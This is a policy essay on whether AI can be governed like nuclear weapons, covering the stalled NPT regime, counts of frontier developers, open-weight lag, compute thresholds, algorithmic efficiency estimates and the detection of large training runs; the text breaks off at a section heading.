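The treaty is in political trouble. Its parties review it every few years, and the 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Vietnam's ambassador, who chaired it, had written four drafts, according to United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). To seek consensus, he had cut a reference to Iran's non-compliance, expressions of concern about North Korea, and a direct call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate new limits, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). AP's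 *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that he did not name the countries that blocked even this version, though the United States and Iran had argued throughout the conference.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) identifies the Iran conflict as the main reason the conference failed, but argues that a dispute over disarmament might have caused it to fail anyway. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states had insisted on removing language that called on them to begin disarmament talks, or even to pursue discussions urgently. Russia, China and Iran then blocked a modest fallback agreement on how to run future reviews.

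The treaty still stays in force for its 191 parties, whether or not they can agree on a text. Agreement is also possible when the great powers are at odds. Chatham House notes that the 1985 conference reached consensus because the United States and the Soviet Union chose to cooperate, even though arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had recently bombed the Iraqi reactor. The United States and Russia have achieved much less together in 2026.

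New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia, without agreed limits for the first time in more than 50 years. The treaty, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that the inspections ended well before the treaty did. The pandemic halted them in 2020, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 both countries had to rely largely on their own intelligence.

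Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow offered to keep the old limits and that Washington declined to hold talks in the current circumstances. President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. Beijing objects that its arsenal is much smaller, and SIPRI's estimate of about 620 Chinese warheads supports this, although China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Even if they did, agreeing on warhead numbers would be much harder.

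Events since 2025 have weakened some parts of the historical claim more than others. The number of nuclear-armed states has not grown. Monitoring works in most countries but has broken down in the one where it matters most. The leading powers' restraint, which the most ambitious AI proposals would need to copy, lasted about half a century and then expired. An AI agreement that held for even ten years would be a considerable success, but the nuclear limits did not outlast the political relationship that produced them.

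### Why so few states built the bomb

Besides inspections and supply controls, protection by an ally may help explain why proliferation was slow. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, which gave these three countries with strong industries and dangerous neighbours less need for a bomb. South Korea began a weapons programme in the 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay, and gave it up under American pressure. SIPRI reports that, as American relations with allies fray today, several European states, including Germany, have shown interest in sharing arrangements with the French and British nuclear forces. These states want another protector rather than their own bomb, but inspections cannot explain the change, because Germany has the same safeguards as before.

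The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves little credit for the many countries that never wanted nuclear weapons or could not have built them, such as those with no serious enemy and no nuclear industry. The states that wanted the bomb most could also stay out of the treaty, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, so its members' record looks better than it would if every state had joined.

The cost of nuclear weapons probably discouraged states that were only mildly interested in them. But it cannot have been decisive for a determined government, since North Korea built them despite being one of the world's poorer countries.

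A fairer test of the regime is to look only at members of the treaty that tried. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were parties without the right to have them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. North Korea alone has succeeded. One success in seven attempts is a good result, but inspections were not the main obstacle in any of the other six cases:

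- Iraq lost a war that it had started for other reasons.
- Israel bombed Syria's reactor.
- South Korea gave in to its protector.
- Yugoslavia abandoned its own programme.
- Libya gave up in 2003 after years of sanctions, soon after Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to it.
- Iran has come under attack twice, and its case is still open.

Coercion therefore achieved much of what people credit to inspections. Its effects are hard to predict, though. Iraq was closer to a bomb ten years after the raid on its reactor than it had been before. Luck also played a part. If Saddam Hussein had invaded Kuwait a few years later, Iraq might already have had a nuclear weapon, and there would probably now be ten nuclear-armed states instead of nine.

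These explanations depend on one another, however, so the inspectors' contribution is not simply whatever the other explanations leave over. A country with little desire for the bomb can safely go without one only as long as it believes that its neighbours are doing the same, and routine inspections are how it finds out. Allies and rivals that want to apply pressure need to know whom to press, and they need others to believe them. Baker suggests that a finding by the IAEA may carry international weight that a claim by one country's intelligence agency would not. Safeguards at declared plants also closed the easiest route to a bomb. Iraq, Syria and Libya went to the trouble of building secret facilities, which suggests that they did not expect to get away with using declared ones.

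Supply controls have a similar record. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, built up Pakistan's enrichment programme with parts bought from European firms, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The controls did not stop him. But his customers had to rely on a smuggler, which brought delays and faulty parts, and Western intelligence agencies could infiltrate his network.

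Inspections and supply controls therefore provided mainly time and information. They could stop a government with a weak interest in nuclear weapons and slow down one with a strong interest. Whether the delay helped depended on how other governments used it. In North Korea's case, other governments had 14 years between the first inspections and the first nuclear test, and they knew from the start that the plutonium figures it reported were wrong.

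## How many developers a regime would have to cover

Governments can gain time and information more easily when they have few parties to watch. The argument that AI can be governed like nuclear technology assumes that only a few organisations, in a few countries, can train a frontier model. The number of countries matters as well as the number of developers, because one government's laws could bind fifty developers in a single country, but covering five developers in five rival countries would require a treaty.

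Estimates of how many developers a regime would have to cover often count different things. Klyman and Piliero's September 2024 article describes AI development as "spanning tens of firms and countries", and reports that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 while governments built two. Belfield wrote that same month that governing frontier AI meant focusing on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. Both can be right, because most notable models are far from the frontier. The number of people who can run a model that someone else has trained is far larger than either count.

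### At the frontier, and a year behind it

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at an arbitrary 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a developer 7 points behind the leader is roughly six months behind.

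Suppose a developer counts as being at the frontier if its best model is within those 7 points. On Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5, six developers qualify. Other cut-offs give other answers:

| Distance from the top score | Developers | Who joins at this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points (about four months) | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 7 points (six months) | 6 | Moonshot, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, xAI |
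| 7.5 points | 8 | DeepSeek, Meta |
| 14 points (a year) | 10 | Z.ai, Thinking Machines |

An extra half point adds two developers, and the scores are uncertain by several points, so the count of six is rough. The number of countries is much steadier. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and the other six are American, if London-based Google DeepMind is counted with its owner. The best European developer in the data, Mistral of France, scored 142.5 with a model from April 2026, about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

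The ten developers within 14 points are also the ones with a model that scores at least as high as GPT-5, last year's frontier. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, barely reaches that score. Belfield's range of 5 to 10 developers has therefore held up for two years, but his description of them as the biggest companies in the world has not, because several of the ten are fairly young and small.

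Newer models have since overtaken Claude Fable 5. In November, the leaders on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (65), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (62) and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60), according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The group behind the leaders can grow quickly. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six labs at the frontier, four of which (Z.ai, xAI, Meta and Moonshot) had arrived within about a month.

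Any count of this kind includes only models with public scores, so it would miss a military laboratory that published nothing or a model that a company kept for its own use.

### What it costs to join

The list is short in large part because training a frontier model is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, though it marks both figures as speculative. If a developer rented chips for $2 an hour each and ran them at 40% of their top speed of 10^15 operations per second, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $700 million, and one the size of GPT-5's about $90 million.

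These sums cover only one successful run. The developer also has to pay for earlier experiments, failed runs, researchers, and the chips used to serve customers afterwards. In 2024, Belfield expected single runs to cost billions of dollars soon and tens of billions later.

Matching last year's frontier is much cheaper than reaching this year's, partly because the compute needed for a fixed level of capability keeps falling. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.2, within a point of GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh as much compute as GPT-5, or some $13 million at the same hypothetical price. By then DeepSeek had the benefit of better methods and of knowing that such a model could be built.

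Dozens of governments could find $700 million if they wanted a frontier model badly enough, so cost does not explain why all ten developers are in two countries. Governments would also need experienced researchers and a very large number of advanced chips, and Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing supply.

### Everyone who can run a model

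Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run it without being able to train one themselves. In April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 as an open-weight model, and it scored 151, slightly above GPT-5. Anyone who could rent a suitable server could then run a model about as capable as the previous year's best. Smaller models can run on home computers. According to the summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card were matching frontier performance within a year.

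Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day in the 2026 period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

That test favors the open models, since it treats one as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is better. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months. They also found that the best open model was on average 8 points behind. The frontier advances 14 points a year and takes almost seven months to gain 8 points, so six months seems a better estimate of the gap than four.

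Other measurements of the lag between open and closed models mostly fall between three and seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. For cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, and Epoch AI estimated six to seven in October.

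Open models may be further behind than public benchmarks suggest. They tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, it adds that private testers often run open models through outside providers, which may make the models look worse than they are.

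The "useful time" in the spread claim, during which few actors have frontier AI, is therefore now around half a year. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November 2026, and both reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's own cyber risk ratings, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If the cyber lag holds, people will be able to download a model with similar skills by about June 2027. OpenAI filters dangerous requests to its own models, but as Klyman and Piliero point out, users who can train a model further can remove its guardrails easily and cheaply.

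Six months is enough to repair a lot of software. It is much too short for negotiating a treaty.

The lag depends on developers' decisions, though, and governments could change those. Last year's frontier capabilities reach everyone because a few developers publish their model weights. If those developers stopped, the capabilities would stay with about ten organisations. The spread claim therefore depends on binding developers half a year behind the frontier as well as the leaders. American law cannot do this alone, because some of the strongest open models have come from the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Publishing weights weakens the monitoring claim less, because somebody still had to train the model in a data centre that inspectors might have found.

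### Distillation and theft

A developer can also gain capability through distillation, in which it sends a large number of questions to a rival's stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can be very cheap. OpenAI charges $40 per million tokens of output for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a million answers of a thousand tokens each would cost $40,000. Training a model with 100 billion weights on those answers would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of what it took to train the same model on 10 trillion tokens.

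The developer still needs a decent model to start from, and distillation mostly passes on what the stronger model shows in its answers. It helps followers keep up more than it helps them get ahead. The seller can also limit it by closing suspicious accounts or hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, but a customer collecting training data may look much like an ordinary heavy user.

This makes the count of six harder to interpret. A developer may score highly partly by distilling the leaders' models, and such a developer would fall behind if the leaders stopped selling access. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of the six depend on distillation.

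Theft of the weights removes the lag, because the thief gets the finished model with no training run to detect. Stealing a nuclear weapon brings the thief no closer to making a second, but someone who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as the available chips allow. A state with its own data centres is therefore a more serious worry than a criminal with a laptop.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders but not a capable state. The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. He gives no evidence, though a successful theft might leave none in public. If he is right, a count based on published scores misses at least one actor at the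 frontier.

### Companies and state programmes

States ran the programmes that produced nuclear weapons. No higher authority could order a state to stop, so other governments had to persuade or force it. The ten AI developers answer to governments that can demand documents, license training runs, inspect buildings and punish executives. If Washington and Beijing both wanted limits, they could impose them on all ten without asking a third country. In this respect the task is easier than negotiating the nonproliferation treaty was.

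Governments have to pass the laws. Wiblin expected the Democrats to hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November 2026 US elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. Overriding a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin considers hard to reach for a law strong enough to matter. Congress can meanwhile question company staff under oath about which models they are training and how much compute they are using, whereas foreign inspectors could not have done the same with the staff of a Soviet weapons laboratory.

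But an AI company earns its money by letting as many people as possible use its best model, whereas a government with a nuclear weapon loses something when others get one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the two models as tools for professional and everyday work, and OpenAI sells them to ordinary subscribers and, through its programming interface, to other businesses. It set Astra's main prices 20% below those of the previous generation after Google released a cheaper rival. A company that held back its strongest model would lose customers to competitors that released theirs.

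Selling access to a model, however, is different from giving away its weights, which nobody can take back once they spread. Wide sale exposes the model to misuse and distillation, but a company that depends on subscriptions has a strong incentive to guard the weights, because a stolen or published copy would let its customers go elsewhere.

### Covering only the first developer

Defenders of the nuclear comparison could answer much of this by narrowing the task. They might argue that the first developer to build a model capable of catastrophe is the one that matters, so a regime has to bind that developer and can cover the others later. This looks practical because every model that has led Epoch AI's index since GPT-4 in March 2023 came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and one government could bind all three without a treaty.

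The reply works if the first developer's lead can be used to make later developers harmless. Suppose a new model is extremely good at finding flaws in software. Its developer could keep it private and give access to the companies that maintain the software, so they can fix the flaws before anyone else has a comparable model. Early tests might also alarm governments enough that they impose binding rules on the remaining developers before those developers catch up.

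The reply fails when each new owner of a model is a separate danger. The tenth model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous than the first, and it is more dangerous if its developer publishes the weights. The reply also doesn't help much if the plan is to stop the leading developer, because the next one then takes the lead.

Even in the favourable cases, the lead may be too short. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. These leads are measured from public release, so a company that kept a model secret might have a longer lead, unless its rivals were doing the same. No one knows in advance which company will be first, so the rules would have to cover all three before the dangerous model existed.

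Software also stays vulnerable after a fix is written, until users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six releases. The fixes were already public, but the updates containing them had not yet reached users.

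## Whether compute can play the part of fissile material

The argument from mechanism requires an input that every developer needs and inspectors can track. Compute is the usual candidate because the other inputs, data and algorithms, are information that people can easily copy.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the production of AI models with that of enriched uranium in an appendix. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and plants enrich it to a low or high level. For AI, chip factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could monitor both.

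The analogy between compute and fissile material is inexact, as the people who proposed it noticed. An enrichment plant changes uranium, whereas a data centre uses chips without changing them, so a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre like an enrichment plant. FLOP then correspond to separative work, the nuclear industry's measure of the effort it takes to separate isotopes. Physics largely fixes how much separative work it takes to turn natural uranium into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material. A better centrifuge does that work faster or with less electricity, but doesn't reduce the amount needed. No known law fixes how many FLOP a given AI capability requires, and most of the problems with treating compute as a stand-in for fissile material follow from that.

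### Property by property

| Property | Fissile material | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | For every weapon | For training, in amounts that keep falling; a copied model needs no new training |
| Countable | By weight and radiation | Chips can be counted one by one, operations only through records or monitoring |
| Excludable | Yes, if a state cannot enrich or reprocess | Yes, for the best chips, while few firms make them |
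| Used up | A weapon consumes it; in storage it lasts for millennia | Chips do one job after another, but go out of date in a few years |
| Separable from civilian use | Largely, by level of enrichment | Hardly, except by scale |
| Fixed danger line | Yes, a few kilograms | No |

Training a frontier model requires chips, just as making a bomb requires fissile material. But each additional bomb needs as much material as the first, while each additional user of a trained model needs only a copy of the weights and enough chips to run it. Nuclear secrets also leak, but Sastry and colleagues point out that a weapon design has often not been enough to obtain a weapon, whereas a person with moderate expertise who obtains a model's weights can skip the training.

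An inspector with access to the chips can easily count them, but the count gives only an upper limit on how much computation the owner has done. Ten thousand chips of the kind in the earlier example can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for some twenty training runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP or one run twenty times as large. The chip count is the same in both cases. Sastry and colleagues list compute as easy to measure, report and verify, but they concede in a second appendix that checking such reports often requires seeing information the owner wants to keep private.

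Because chips are reusable, a regime can never consider a batch of them accounted for. A chip used for weather forecasts in January can be used for a forbidden training run in February. But chips also become obsolete, which helps the regulator. A state cut off from new chips falls behind within a few years, even if it keeps all its old ones. Cutting off a state's supply of plutonium does nothing about its existing stock, because plutonium from the 1960s still works in a bomb.

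Civilian use is harder to separate, as Klyman and Piliero argued. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators leave small-scale computing alone and focus only on large concentrations of AI chips. This gives regulators a threshold, much as 20% enrichment does for uranium, but it is based on scale rather than danger. Most of the computing above the threshold serves ordinary customers, and a specialised model with a dangerous skill can fall below it because such a model may take little compute to train.

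### The critics' best case

Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, objects that compute has no fixed danger line. He thinks a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target", because it depends on how good the algorithms are. An inspector who finds 8 kg of plutonium missing knows what somebody could make with it, whatever the year, but one who discovers 10^25 unreported FLOP has to work out what that much compute can do with current algorithms.

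Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no such goods. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken advanced ones into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms let developers manage with fewer. If the compute-heavy approach to AI stops producing breakthroughs, as OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever fears it might, a shortage of the best chips may not hold back even the most advanced models.

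They also doubt that the frontier is the right thing to control. If freely available models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, states have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips, and a regime that watches a few leading companies will miss most of the uses that matter.

Their last argument is that AI's strategic value grows gradually, while that of nuclear weapons comes with the first one. Even one crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, which become more valuable to a state as they improve, so a treaty against the spread of AI would have no single event to prevent.

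Horowitz and Kahn overstate part of their case when they describe plutonium and enriched uranium as scarce minerals. Both are manufactured, and many countries have uranium ore. Most countries lacked the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which Pakistan, North Korea and Iran all acquired. Fissile material and advanced chips are both scarce because few can manufacture them, and in both cases that can change. Horowitz and Kahn also grant that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, which is close to what the more cautious defenders of compute controls claim.

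The argument that compute's value rises by degrees works well against a treaty like the NPT, which sorts states into those with the bomb and those without. It works less well against a treaty like New START, which limited two countries that already had thousands of warheads. If a little more compute brings only a little more capability, inspection even becomes easier in one respect. A small violation brings only a small advantage, so inspectors can tolerate measurement errors that would be unacceptable for plutonium.

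Some capabilities, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, may still arrive at a fairly definite point. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, if anyone builds it, might give its creator a lasting, all-or-nothing advantage. For capabilities like these, it matters a great deal how long a compute threshold remains effective.

### How a threshold erodes

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took C FLOP to train, and that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor e each year. (Here e is just a rate, and has nothing to do with the mathematical constant.) After t years, a developer needs only

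C / e^t

FLOP to reach the same capability. Turned round, the time it takes for the requirement to fall from C to some lower level L is

t = log(C / L) / log(e)

If the capability first takes 10^27 FLOP, the requirement has to fall a hundredfold to reach 10^25. That takes about 4.2 years if e is 3, 2.6 if e is 6, and 1.7 if e is 16. At the hypothetical rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the cost of the run falls from about $1.4 billion to $14 million. A well-funded start-up can then afford a run that only governments and the richest companies could pay for before.

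Chips also improve, so the same money buys more compute each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the gain from Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip performance, at 32-fold over ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year. If e is 3, the cost of the capability then falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, and it falls a hundredfold in 3.2 years instead of the 4.2 years it would take without better chips.

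### The dispute over the rate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 for e, from a 2024 study. The best-known single figure is 3, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024 after looking at models from 2012 to 2023. That figure covers only the first phase of training.

Several newer estimates are much higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with Artificial Analysis's capability scores for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of capability, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, to measure how quickly the compute requirement fell. The median of these lines gives an e of 16, and an average weighted by his judgement of each line gives 57. He also compared two models from the Chinese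 company Alibaba. The second, released seven and a half months after the first, outperformed it using about a tenth of the compute, which would be about a 40-fold reduction a year if that rate continued.

| Estimate | e | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first phase of training only | 3 | 4.2 |
| Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 | 4 | 3.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), main method | 6 | 2.6 |
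| Anson Ho's guess in 2026 | 10 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57 | 1.1 |

Amodei's guess appears in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post that collects several such figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates capability from many benchmarks at once. Its appendix also compares models directly, much as Scher does, with a median of 10 and a range from 2 to 400, which the paper describes as quite unreliable.

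Anson Ho, who worked on some of these estimates, reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He guesses 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, which corresponds to anything from 6.6 years to 1.2 years. He adds that his answer might change from day to day.

The data are thin because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so one unusual model can change the slope of a whole trend line. Scher's trend lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two models that used compute inefficiently, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher left them out, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers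 tune newer models more heavily to the benchmarks. Both agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for the quantity Scher was measuring.

The relevant quantity for a threshold is catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that already exists. Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier, partly because of distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so part of the apparent fall comes from compute that somebody else has already used. If a treaty stopped the leaders from training bigger models, catch-up would probably slow down too.

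Some evidence also suggests that the rate of algorithmic progress varies with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Ho reports that the Transformer's advantage was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating that trend to 10^23 gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold, although the experiments stopped at 10^18. The paper attributes most of the gain at 2023 scale to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. If the paper is right, developers with small budgets miss much of the improvement that those with large budgets get.

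*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that published rates still differed by a factor of ten in October 2026. For catch-up, the evidence favours a rate well above 3. A government that planned on a hundredfold fall in two years would be near the middle of the recent estimates, but could easily be wrong by a year either way.

### Gains that a training threshold misses

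Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when they run it, usually by letting it reason at length before it replies. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a finding that, on some benchmarks, the first reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer. It also reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by using a smaller model and concentrating on the later phase of training. A rule based only on training compute would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

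This weakens the case for a training threshold more than the case for tracking chips, because long reasoning still needs chips. A company needs a great many to serve millions of users or run thousands of copies of a model as researchers, but a criminal who wants one good answer needs far fewer. For the example model with 100 billion weights, a billion tokens of reasoning take only 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a thirty-thousandth of the compute used in its training run. Scher cites a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each.

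Spreading a training run over many sites, one of the developments that worried Belfield, makes large buildings a less reliable clue, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, so sales records and chip registers remain useful. Developers normally keep their chips close together because the chips constantly exchange data, which is slower over long distances. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on about a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about one eight-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so the run shows that the method works, but not that it works at the frontier.

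AI-assisted research may be the most serious of these problems, since it could speed up algorithmic progress itself. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that AI tools made research engineers at leading companies about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year, and 1.6 times a little later. If all algorithmic progress were 1.6 times as fast, a hundredfold fall in the compute needed for a given capability would take 2.6 years instead of 4.2. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers also spend time waiting for experiments that need scarce compute.

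Tadepalli models a feedback loop in which AI systems improve algorithms, and the better algorithms let the same chips do more research, which improves the algorithms again. For this loop to accelerate without extra chips or people, each doubling of research effort has to more than double both the amount of research the chips can do and the ceiling set by the tasks that only humans can do. His central estimate is that each doubling of effort produces 3.45 doublings of the ceiling and 1.07 doublings of the amount of research, the latter just above the break-even point of 1. The loop accelerated in 49% of his simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The rate of efficiency progress, which determines how quickly a threshold erodes, therefore also strongly affects whether the erosion speeds up. His model leaves out the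 compute needed for training and experiments, which could slow the loop.

Regulators would have difficulty finding out. The evaluation organisation METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

### What a falling threshold can still do

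Defenders of compute controls can answer that the leaders benefit from better algorithms too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have grown about 5-fold a year. If e is 6 for everyone, a leader whose runs grow at that rate gains the equivalent of 30 times as much compute each year, while a follower with a fixed budget gains the equivalent of 6 times as much. The follower keeps improving on last year's results but falls further behind. Scale also helps developers exploit new ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some improvements help little, or even do harm, until developers apply them in large runs. GPT-5 is an exception to the rule that the best model takes the most training compute, though its developer was still one of the world's largest chip users.

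How reassuring this is depends on the danger. A government that worries about a rival's AI being better than its own cares about the gap between them, and compute is a fair guide to that gap. But even a wide gap doesn't reduce the risk that someone will use AI to help make a pathogen.

Regulators could also lower the threshold as efficiency improves. Sastry and colleagues want them to review it at least once a year. With e at 10, a threshold of 10^27 FLOP has to fall to 10^26 after a year and 10^25 after two. Each reduction brings in more developers, so the regime gradually loses the small number of parties that made it attractive. Belfield instead expected thresholds to rise over time so that they would catch only a few frontier systems. Both policies make sense, but a single threshold cannot serve both, because it would have to rise to keep covering only the leaders and fall to keep covering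 a particular danger.

It is hard to choose how fast to lower the line when nobody knows e. If regulators lower it 3-fold a year and e is actually 16, then after two years the line stands at about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, while the dangerous capability needs only 3.9 × 10^24, 28 times less. Lowering the line faster would be safer but would burden many harmless projects. Within one country, an agency can make such changes by regulation, but rival states would have to agree in advance on a formula or on a technical body with the power to decide. The IAEA's figures for enriched uranium have not changed since at least 1980.

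The most modest reply is that even a temporary delay is worth having. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may determine when and to whom a capability spreads, rather than whether it does. They want governments to use the interval to build defences with the large computers they can still control. On the recent estimates, a hundredfold margin gives them between one and four years, but only if the weights stay secret.

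## Whether large AI projects can be detected and verified

Compute controls gain time only if governments can tell whether their rivals are complying. To do that, they must find the data centres, count the chips inside and work out what the chips are computing. Satellites already reveal most of the very large sites. Counting chips requires records and access, much as counting containers of uranium does for nuclear inspectors. Working out what the chips are computing is far harder, and nobody has yet demonstrated a method that would work against a government determined to evade it.

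### The size of a training run

Suppose a treaty forbids unapproved training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, and a developer wants to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. A chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP and the developer needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of the power for other equipment, the whole system draws about 40 MW.

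| Run completed in 100 days | Chips | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | $87 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | $870 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | $8.7 billion |

(The last column assumes $30,000 per chip, the price Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100.)

The biggest known sites are much larger than 40 MW. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus complex in Ohio draws roughly 691 MW, according to TechSpot. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW for that site's computers and computing speed equal to that of 199,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 MW and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

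If all the chips at Omaha could work on a single run, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days. Horinger's would take about 36. So a company or government that already owns a large site doesn't need to build a secret one for a run of this size. It can use a known data centre for a few weeks, and inspectors who have found the building would still have to find out what its chips are being used for.

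### Finding the building

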